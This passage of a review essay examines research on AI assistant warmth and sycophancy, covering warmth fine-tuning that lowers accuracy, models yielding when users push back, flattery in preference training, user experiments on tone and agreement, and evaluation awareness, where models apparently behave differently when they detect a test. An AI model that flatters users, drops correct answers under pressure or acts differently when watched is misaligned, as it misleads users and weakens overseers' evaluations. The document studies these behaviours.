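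The second explanation is preference training, in which developers commonly ask people to compare replies and then train the model to produce the sort they prefer. If raters tend to favour kind replies over correct ones, the model will have learned to put harmony ahead of accuracy, and fine-tuning for warmth could amplify that tendency. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving warmth training to models that have never had preference training. If those models still lose accuracy, raters' preferences can't be the whole cause.

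The rewriting instructions may also have contributed, because they required GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate users' feelings. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings might start to validate beliefs too. If so, the loss of accuracy would depend on how a developer defines warmth, and an assistant trained to be patient, courteous and plain-spoken might not become less accurate.

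### Does telling a model to be friendly have the same cost?

Many developers make a model warmer by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message, instead of fine-tuning it. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with their own warmth instructions and found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than with fine-tuning. On plain questions, the instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points but raised Llama-70B's by about the same amount. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and up to 12 for Llama-70B.

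Shi and colleagues found the effects just as hard to predict. The Oxford instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. It halved Llama-8B's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on school mathematics problems from 39% to 65%, probably because a long, detailed prompt happened to help the model reason. A developer who adds a line about friendliness can't assume that it is harmless or harmful without testing the model on the questions its users will ask.

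The experiments are weaker evidence about assistants from the largest companies, which train their models far more elaborately and disclose little about how. That training might balance warmth and accuracy better than fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten replies does. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using similarly simple fine-tuning. If so, the findings apply most directly to products for lonely and distressed people.

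### Training warmth and honesty together

If the link between warmth and error is only a learned habit, better training examples should be able to break it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training a model on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, or rewarding it for warmth and accuracy together.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o write replies in a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law; a professional one for medicine and safety; a firm one for users with mistaken opinions; and a warm one for emotional support. For comparison, they also had it answer all the same questions warmly. Training on either set reduced accuracy far less than training on the donated conversations had, which supports their point about mismatched training.

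After uniformly warm training, all three models still scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. The versions with a varied tone did better in each case. The team did not include a version with a neutral tone this time, so the result has the same weakness they had criticised in the Oxford study. In their first experiment, the warm models had scored higher on this test than the models trained on unaltered replies.

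Varying the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. The best result was for Llama-8B, which resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. Varying the tone also made the models somewhat less warm. Across six measures of empathy and three models, the uniformly warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons, and one varied-tone model scored lower on five of the six measures than it had before training.

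The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each reply, and scored replies mainly on empathy. In a single run on one model, empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell. This is roughly what one would expect when accuracy isn't scored, so the result is a reasonable argument for the combined reward that the Oxford team proposed.

### Sycophancy in newer models

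Developers now measure sycophancy before they release a model and report the results in a system card, a document describing the model's performance in testing. In late 2025, according to *protecting well being of users*, an Anthropic post, the company's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In April 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* reported that Opus 4.7 had scored about as well as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Those scores came from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which rates how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Anthropic's expert testers still found that Opus 4.7 tended to give way when users pushed back.

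Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from later in 2026, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also records a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The trade-off seems to run in the opposite direction here, with less flattery and slightly less kindness. This comparison doesn't prove that either change caused the other, but a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase in "wet blanket" responses.

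These scores call for some caution because they depend heavily on the test. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment that put ten models through medical conversations in which the user pushed back increasingly hard. The experiment ranked the models differently from an earlier sycophancy test.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes a model more careful, a low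 sycophancy score would understate how sycophantic the model is with a lonely user at home.

The audits also do not isolate warmth, because they compare models that differ in size, data and training. A newer model could be warmer than its predecessor and less sycophantic for unrelated reasons. Measuring how warmth affects accuracy in a current model would require two versions of it that differ only in manner, and usually only the developer can make these for the leading commercial models.

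## Experiments on tone: do people accept more errors from a warm assistant?

Training a model to be warm can change what it says as well as how it says it, so researchers isolate the effect of tone by presenting the same answers in two styles and comparing how people respond. Four such experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced results that seem to conflict. People agreed more often with a cheerful chatbot's mistakes in one experiment, but caught more of a courteous chatbot's mistakes in another. In a third, people found false health advice more credible when an assistant gave it in a conversational style. In the fourth, a test of persuasion, the plainest assistant changed people's minds the most.

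### Lenient users and poor judges

A user can end up accepting more wrong answers for either of two reasons. She may have become readier to accept whatever the assistant tells her, or she may have become worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these changes. It uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are the a_right and a_wrong of the earlier formula: the shares of right and wrong answers that a person accepts. Sensitivity measures how well she distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and response bias measures how readily she accepts answers of any kind:

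sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative bias means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive bias means she leans towards rejecting them.

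The table compares the invented user from the earlier example, who became more lenient when the assistant's tone was warm, with another whose judgement gets worse instead.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 87.5% | 40% | 1.40 | −0.45 |
| Warm tone, more lenient user | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Warm tone, poorer judge | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |

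Both users accept more errors when the tone is warm. But the lenient user also accepts more right answers, so she is right more often overall if the assistant is accurate enough. The poorer judge is right less often, however accurate the assistant is. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, she is right 73.6% of the time when the tone is warm and 82% when it is neutral. Researchers who count only accepted errors can't distinguish the two users.

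### Two quizzes with opposite results

Yazan and colleagues designed the six-question quiz in *The Decision to Verify* partly to test warmth. For each question, they had a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 write a right answer and a wrong one in its usual style. A warm chatbot then rewrote both, adding praise, emojis and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The wrong one was the malaria mosquito, which kills far more people but is a type of insect rather than a single animal, and doesn't eat people.

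When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Warmth raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.72, roughly doubling the odds (p = 0.030, so a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). The increase was almost as large when the chatbot was right, at 0.66, but its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057). For an average participant and question, these estimates imply that warmth raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 35% to 53%, and of right answers from about 75% to 85%.

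Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers. They suggest that people who found conflicting information elsewhere became uncertain, and that warmth then made them more likely to side with the chatbot. If so, warmth should increase agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The team did not test for that difference, and their estimates give little sign of it: the two effects differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. Putting the implied acceptance rates into the formulas above gives a sensitivity of 1.05 for the plain chatbot and 0.98 for the warm one, while bias moves from −0.15 to −0.57. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept answers rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a considerable change in that ability.

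Even the increase in agreement is uncertain. The team tested for an effect of warmth in eight analyses, and only the one for agreement with wrong answers was statistically significant. If the eight had been independent, chance alone would have produced at least one significant result about a third of the time. The team had predicted that warmth would increase agreement, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But when they analysed agreement with right and wrong answers together, the effect was smaller (0.47) and not significant (p = 0.077).

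Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. One reason is that each question had four options, so people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one among the other three. When the plain chatbot was wrong, the average participant rejected its answer about 65% of the time but chose the right answer only about 15% of the time. Many of the people who accepted a wrong answer because the chatbot was warm would therefore have been wrong with the plain chatbot too.

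Warmth also did not detectably change how much people checked the chatbot's answers. Participants could use web search or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. This suggests that checking is largely a matter of habit, but the estimates for warmth were too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Few participants seem to have thought about the chatbot's manner. When asked how they had decided whether to trust it, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason for distrust. One complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

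Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a more considerate manner made people accept fewer errors. ("Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as true.) They gave a hard quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions to 196 students aged 18 to 23 at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point. The 76 who worked alone got 39% right. The other 120 had help from a simulated chatbot, which gave correct answers to 21 questions and wrong answers to nine.

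The chatbot answered 68 of these students in ordinary chatbot prose, which the team treated as neutral. The other 52 received the same answers with two "politeness markers" added, which are words that make a statement less likely to offend. For example, the false answer about who designed Hearst Castle credited an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni, and the polite version used the phrase "with respect" to describe his efforts.

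Pak and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 25% for the neutral chatbot and 20% for the polite one, with hit rates of 64% and 62%. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions. If the false-alarm rates were shares of the false answers and the hit rates were shares of the true ones, students could not have scored above 67%, even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected a false one, but the reported scores were 68% and 69%. On this reading, students accepted about 7.5 of the neutral chatbot's nine false answers and six of the polite one's, and about 19 of the 21 true answers from either.

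The published sensitivity scores are 0.79 for the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for the polite one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team seems to have calculated them from the rates as reported, so they may be wrong. Adjusting the rates and applying the formulas above to the group averages gives sensitivities of about 0.40 for the neutral chatbot and 0.77 for the polite one, and biases of about −1.17 and −0.82 respectively. Either way, the students with the polite chatbot were better at telling true answers from false ones and less inclined to accept whatever it told them. But they also rejected slightly more true answers, so their advantage in the quiz was only about a third of a question.

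Pak and colleagues had expected politeness to make people more cautious, because people in a 2023 study by Guyton, Pak and Rovira had performed better with less polite automation. Guyton and colleagues suggested that a curt system makes people doubt that they can manage alone, so they rely on it more. This reliance helps when the system is reliable but hurts when it invents answers. Pak and colleagues had not expected politeness to improve sensitivity. They suggest that it did so by making students pay closer attention, since those with the polite chatbot rated the quiz as more mentally demanding. Students did not trust the polite chatbot more than the neutral one.

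The wording of the answers may also explain part of the result. The polite version of the Hearst Castle answer ended with the comment that Fabbroni's role "warrants polite further inquiry", while the neutral version ended with the high prices his drawings had fetched at auction. A student could easily have taken the polite ending as a hint that the story was doubtful. If other false answers had similar endings, the students were responding to a difference in content as well as tone.

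In this study, the students who heard the polite chatbot relied on its false answers less. Mathur and colleagues nevertheless cite it in the introduction to their 2026 paper on Robin, a fictional home assistant, to support the claim that users rely on an assistant because it sounds polite.

### Credibility and persuasion

The other two experiments did not mix right and wrong answers, so they can't separate leniency from poor judgement. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave people only misinformation. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent the assistant one question from a list, received a false reply and rated the assistant's credibility, according to McVerry's (2026) university news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The experiment combined two reply styles, one more conversational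 than the other, with four arrangements for verifying the reply, making eight groups.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao told McVerry that people put more trust in even absurd misinformation, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, when it came from "a very conversational AI".

Liao and Sundar attribute the difference to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines, unlike people, are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. This belief makes people wary, and a conversational reply is less likely to bring it to mind than one that reads like a printout, so people trust the conversational assistant more.

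The team registered its plan before collecting data, so the result is less likely to come from trying many analyses. But a higher rating does not mean people believed the claim. Someone might move from finding the ginger advice ridiculous to finding it merely doubtful, and still choose chemotherapy. Because every reply was false, the experiment also can't show whether the conversational style made people more gullible or would have raised the credibility of true advice just as much.

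Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested persuasion on a question with no right answer. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that planned to install an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they made the decision again and gave a new confidence rating.

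The assistant used the same prepared arguments for everyone, in either a plain or a warm tone. The warm version praised people's questions and added emojis. For half of the participants, the assistant also tailored the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The table gives the average fall in confidence in the experts, in points.

| | Plain manner | Warm manner |
|---|---|---|
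| General explanation | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Tailored explanation | 4.4 | 8.2 |

With a general explanation, the plain assistant was more persuasive than the warm one by about 7.7 points after adjusting for differences between participants (p = 0.022). With a tailored explanation, the warm assistant was slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't reliable. How warm the assistants seemed can't explain this pattern, because the assistant people rated least warm was the most persuasive and the one they rated warmest came second.

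Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant seemed cold but competent, which may have suited a decision that called for accuracy. They cite research in which cold but competent sources persuaded people better than warm but incompetent ones when people wanted to be accurate. Praise and emojis may also have made the assistant look less competent or too eager to persuade. Warmth and tailoring may have worked better together because a reference to someone's hobbies fits a friendly assistant but seems out of place in a plain one. The team tested none of these explanations. The sample was also too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

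Many participants changed their decisions, but warmth made no detectable difference. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with shares ranging from 54% to 60% across the four versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. Some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and the experiment had no group without an assistant to show how many. Even so, the contrast between the two shares suggests that people readily sided with an AI against experts, even when its manner was plain. It is impossible to tell whether this did any harm, because nobody in the story was right or wrong.

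*The Decision to Verify* also cites a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people placed more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser, although its advice was objectively worse. This suggests that an appealing manner can lead users to trust worse advice. But the study does not isolate the effect of tone, because the quality of the advice differed too. Extroversion also differs from agreeableness, since a person can be outgoing without being kind.

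### Why the results conflict

The four experiments differed in almost everything except their interest in tone.

| Experiment | What made the manner warmer | Participants | What was at stake | Effect of the warmer manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, six-question quiz | Praise, emojis, a friendly offer | 199 adults, average age 46 | A bonus of up to 60p | More agreement with wrong answers, and probably with right ones |
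| Pak and colleagues, 30-question quiz | Two polite phrases in each answer | 196 students, 120 of them with a chatbot | A quiz "grade" | Fewer false answers accepted |
| Liao and Sundar, health advice | A more conversational style | 477 adults online | Nothing | False advice more credible |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis | 407 UK adults, average age 41 | Nothing | Less persuasion unless tailored, and no detectable change in decisions |

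The warmer styles have little in common. "Amazing question!" flatters the user, while "with respect" is courteous and can sound stiff. Pak and colleagues asked for the polite answers to be "less conversational" and more like an encyclopedia entry, so their polite chatbot may have been the more machine-like of the two, in Liao and Sundar's terms. If a conversational style raises trust and formal courtesy doesn't, the two experiments may not conflict. None of the four relied on sympathy or reassurance. Both were central to the warm models that the Oxford team trained, and they are what a frightened or lonely person is most likely to receive. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future experiments convey warmth through empathy and responsiveness.

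Differences in style can't fully explain the conflicting results, however. The two experiments by Yazan and colleagues used nearly the same praise and emojis, and in each the warm version scored about 0.9 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale. Yet warmth increased agreement in the quiz and reduced persuasion in the flood study. The tasks were quite different. In the quiz, people who checked an answer often found sources that disagreed, and siding with the chatbot was an easy way to resolve the disagreement. In the flood study, they had to weigh an argument against the judgement of experts, and emojis may have looked out of place.

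A plain manner can also suggest opposite things. It may remind people that they are dealing with a machine that can't understand them, the belief Liao and Sundar describe, or it may suggest that the machine is objective and competent, as Yazan and colleagues suppose. Which impression is stronger could depend on the question. Someone asking about her own illness may want to feel understood, while someone judging a flood budget may want a detached analyst. If so, the same pair of warm and plain assistants should produce opposite results on personal and technical questions, a prediction that none of the four experiments tested.

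The "neutral" assistants, including the plain chatbot in the quiz, were also already fairly warm, which limits what these experiments can show. The plain assistants in the flood study averaged 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of 4, and even the brusque Robin scored 3.2 out of 5 for agreeableness. The experiments therefore compare a friendly assistant with a friendlier one. If most of the effect of warmth comes from the ordinary friendliness of a modern chatbot, adding emojis will reveal little of it, and a null result won't show whether that friendliness is safe. A better comparison would include an assistant that is civil but makes no effort to be liked.

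Feedback may matter even more than tone. The students in the experiment by Pak and colleagues learned after every question whether their own answer was correct, so they could soon discover that the chatbot was often wrong. Once they knew this, they had a reason to read closely, and a polite phrase may have made them more attentive rather than less. Participants in the other experiments got no such feedback. Most people who ask an assistant about their health at home don't get it either, since a bad answer may have no visible effect for weeks, or none that they connect with the answer.

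The low stakes make it hard to apply any of these results to serious decisions. People might check advice about a blood thinner much more carefully than an answer to a quiz question about tigers, or they might be too worried to check it well. The quiz by Yazan and colleagues may also have attracted unusual people, because participants had to install software that tracked their browsing, and most of those who began the survey quit when they learned this. None of the four teams specifically recruited people who were lonely, ill or cognitively impaired.

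Finally, the experiments were too small to answer the most important question, whether warmth makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to accept any answer. If warmth raised the log-odds of accepting wrong answers by 0.5 more than those of accepting right ones, an experiment like the six-question quiz would need roughly 1,400 participants, rather than 199, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This estimate treats responses to right and wrong answers as independent, and the number could be lower if they are not. Detecting a difference of the same size between vulnerable and other users would take about four times as many participants.

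## Experiments on agreement: what flattery and validation do to judgement

Suppose a widower hangs up on his daughter after she suggests he give up driving, and later asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. The chatbot has only his account, and he can't look up the right answer. It can side with him or not, and do either warmly or plainly. The experiments on tone varied only an assistant's manner. To study sycophancy, researchers have to vary its stance, meaning whether it sides with the user. The most useful experiments vary stance and manner separately.

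### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 language models three collections of messages about personal matters. They then measured how often the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

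| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | No figure | 47% |

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely". The number appears to be the average of three differences in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, models approved more than twice as often as the people who had answered the same questions. The other two figures are less useful for comparing models with people. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the team chose posts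 whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

The rates also exclude most replies to two of the collections, because those replies took no explicit side. A typical model's rate for advice requests is based on 885 of 3,027 replies. For the Reddit posts, according to the first version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the models had to give only a verdict, so they could not reply that both sides had a point. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced.

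A model that often approves of users isn't necessarily shifting its answers to suit them, because it might be just as lenient about strangers. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, therefore described each conflict to a model twice, once in the words of the person asking and once neutrally, in the third person. On their scale, 0.5 means the model blames the person equally in both cases, and a higher score means it is more lenient when that person is asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so on average they showed no favouritism. An older open model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56.

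A model that judges a family quarrel evenly may still abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers after the user had stated an opinion. It agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where an unbiased model would average 50%. When a scripted user repeatedly disputed its answers to factual questions, its final accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

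### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or found them at fault. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving assistant compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

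| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of replies | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

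The effects were smaller but still considerable when people discussed their own conflicts. In the live chat, people with the approving assistant felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Their trust in the assistant's ability and honesty was also a little under half a point higher.

People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in it, which is closer to behaviour than a rating of willingness. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

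The experiment most relevant to the argument about warmth tested each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like, the other like a close friend's. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This kind of harm can therefore occur without a friendly tone, and making an assistant sound more like a machine probably wouldn't prevent it. Labelling a reply as human or AI also made no detectable difference to people's judgements, although they trusted the replies labelled human more.

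The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare an approving assistant with a critical one, without a neutral one. In the live chat, the approving assistant was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.03 points could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that condemnation made them less sure, or both. The team had a sensible reason for leaving out a neutral assistant, which was that people often took neutral replies as approval. But the omission leaves open how much harm an agreeable assistant does compared with one that lays out both sides.

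### Attempts to check the result

Several of the same researchers later had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This casts some doubt on the idea that agreement narrows people's view of a quarrel, but it isn't a failed replication, because the experiment measured only blame and perspective-taking. The widower could feel more justified in hanging up without thinking any worse of his daughter.

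Naveed and Fain, working independently of that group, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with an AI assistant, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between sycophantic assistants, ordinary ones and those instructed to put accuracy first. But people lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. This suggests that part of the effect in the quarrel experiments came from criticism making people doubt themselves. Whether such doubt is good depends on whether their original opinion was right, which nobody can establish for a question like the four-day week.

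Other work supports the original concern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, and its title gives the main result. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is especially useful because its task had a right answer. The 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Someone who sees only examples that fit their first guess will grow more confident in it without getting closer to the truth, even if every example is accurate.

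None of these studies repeats the live-chat experiment with the same comparison and the same questions. The closest is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people had the same kind of conversation, but all with the approving assistant.

### Agreement in a neutral voice

Sun and Wang's experiment is the most direct test of how stance and manner combine. They had 224 Americans aged 18 to 69 discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. An "adaptive" version then argued for that opinion, while a "consistent" version kept presenting both sides. Each version was either complimentary, with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

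Afterwards, people rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to give a score for authenticity, out of 7:

| | Kept giving both sides | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. The difference between these two effects (the interaction) was statistically significant but small (p = 0.033), accounting for about 2% of the variation. The published standard errors imply that neither effect would be significant by itself. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that compliments change how people see agreement than that a neutral chatbot seems more authentic when it agrees than when it is balanced.

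The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate impression. It suggested that agreement lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot by making it seem less authentic, and raised trust in the neutral one by making it seem more authentic. The adaptive chatbots also provoked less irritation and fault-finding, while the complimentary ones gave people more of a sense of human contact, and both effects were associated with greater trust. But people rated the chatbot's authenticity and their own trust in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other.

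Participants also barely noticed the difference in demeanour. They scored the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities like warmth and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. A bigger contrast might have produced a larger or different effect. The conversations did not change people's attitudes to self-driving cars overall, so the study's findings are about people's opinions of the chatbot rather than its effect on their judgement.

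Still, agreement is probably harder to notice in a neutral voice. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when several together look like a strategy. Praise is also visible in the reply itself, whereas to detect a shift in stance, the widower would have to know what the chatbot would have told his daughter. He could find out by asking again as if he were her, but few people would think of that. The participants at least saw a balanced overview before the chatbot took their side, but someone who opens a conversation with his own opinion doesn't get one.

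In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the approving assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the paper's first version, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the assistant disapproved as when it approved. In the experiment with human and AI labels, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A dry, even tone could therefore make agreement more persuasive if people take it as a sign of impartiality. But in the experiment with warm and machine-like styles, agreement was about as influential in either style.

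People seem to recognise flattery when it is strong enough. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed 501 people replies to personal conflicts and another 502 replies to conflicts at work. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and politely supportive, to fawning. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies became less critical, then fell as the flattery became excessive. The levels differed in both stance and tone, so either could have put people off.

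### Why agreement pays

If people like and return to assistants that agree with them, a developer who follows their ratings will build more of the same. Nobody has to intend this. In preference training, developers fit a reward score that predicts which replies people will choose, then train the model to score well without straying too far from how it behaved before. In the standard mathematical form of this method, if an agreeing reply scores higher than an equally good disagreeing one by δ, then full training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

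new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(δ/β)

Here β is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, δ is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise more than sevenfold, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of 88%, but they illustrate how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

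*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's choices can bias the score used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and how that score can then make a model more sycophantic. It describes earlier evidence for this process as mostly observational and unable to separate the possible causes. At least one developer has admitted such a case. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 and blamed its flattery on a focus on short-term user satisfaction.

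People's preference for sycophantic assistants is well documented. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to think it gave the most useful advice. People may recognise sycophancy and want it anyway, at least when the subject is personal.

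But more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first assistant at 3.73 out of 5 and in the ordinary one at 4.26. Two assistants instructed to be more sycophantic than usual did no better than the ordinary one. Together with the inverted U that Yu and Rau found, this suggests that ratings give developers a reason to make assistants moderately and pleasantly agreeable, but not blatantly so. That offers users some protection against fawning, but not against moderate agreement, which they are least likely to notice.

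It is also unclear how much of the preference is for agreement and how much is for courtesy. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare pairs of replies that both told someone they were in the wrong. In one reply of each pair, the writer was more "receptive", acknowledging the person's view and looking for common ground before disagreeing. People rated the receptive versions of Reddit comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For replies from AI models, which were already fairly receptive, the difference was only 0.13 points. A developer might therefore be able to please users without taking their side. But these participants were judging advice to strangers, and the widower might be less pleased to be told tactfully that he was in the wrong.

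This result also complicates efforts to measure sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite critical comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the comments scored higher on common tests of "social sycophancy", which treat validation and indirect language as sycophantic. A company that trained its assistant to score low on such tests could make it colder without making it more independent.

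### Do the results apply to vulnerable people?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable. Their participants averaged 38 years old, and the effects persisted after the team adjusted for personal traits. The first version of the paper lists these traits as age, gender, race, personality, and attitudes to and use of AI. It does not list loneliness, distress or cognitive impairment. The team also tested whether any of the traits changed the size of the effects. In one experiment, agreement had more influence on participants with a positive attitude to AI, but the paper reports no such result for age.

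That finding supports only a limited conclusion, because the experiments could detect the average effect of agreement much more easily than a difference between groups. If a quarter of the 800 people in the live chat had been lonely, the published margin of error implies that the extra effect on them would have needed to be about three-quarters of a point for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average effect was 1.03 points, so agreement could have influenced lonely people 50% more than everyone else without the experiment showing it.

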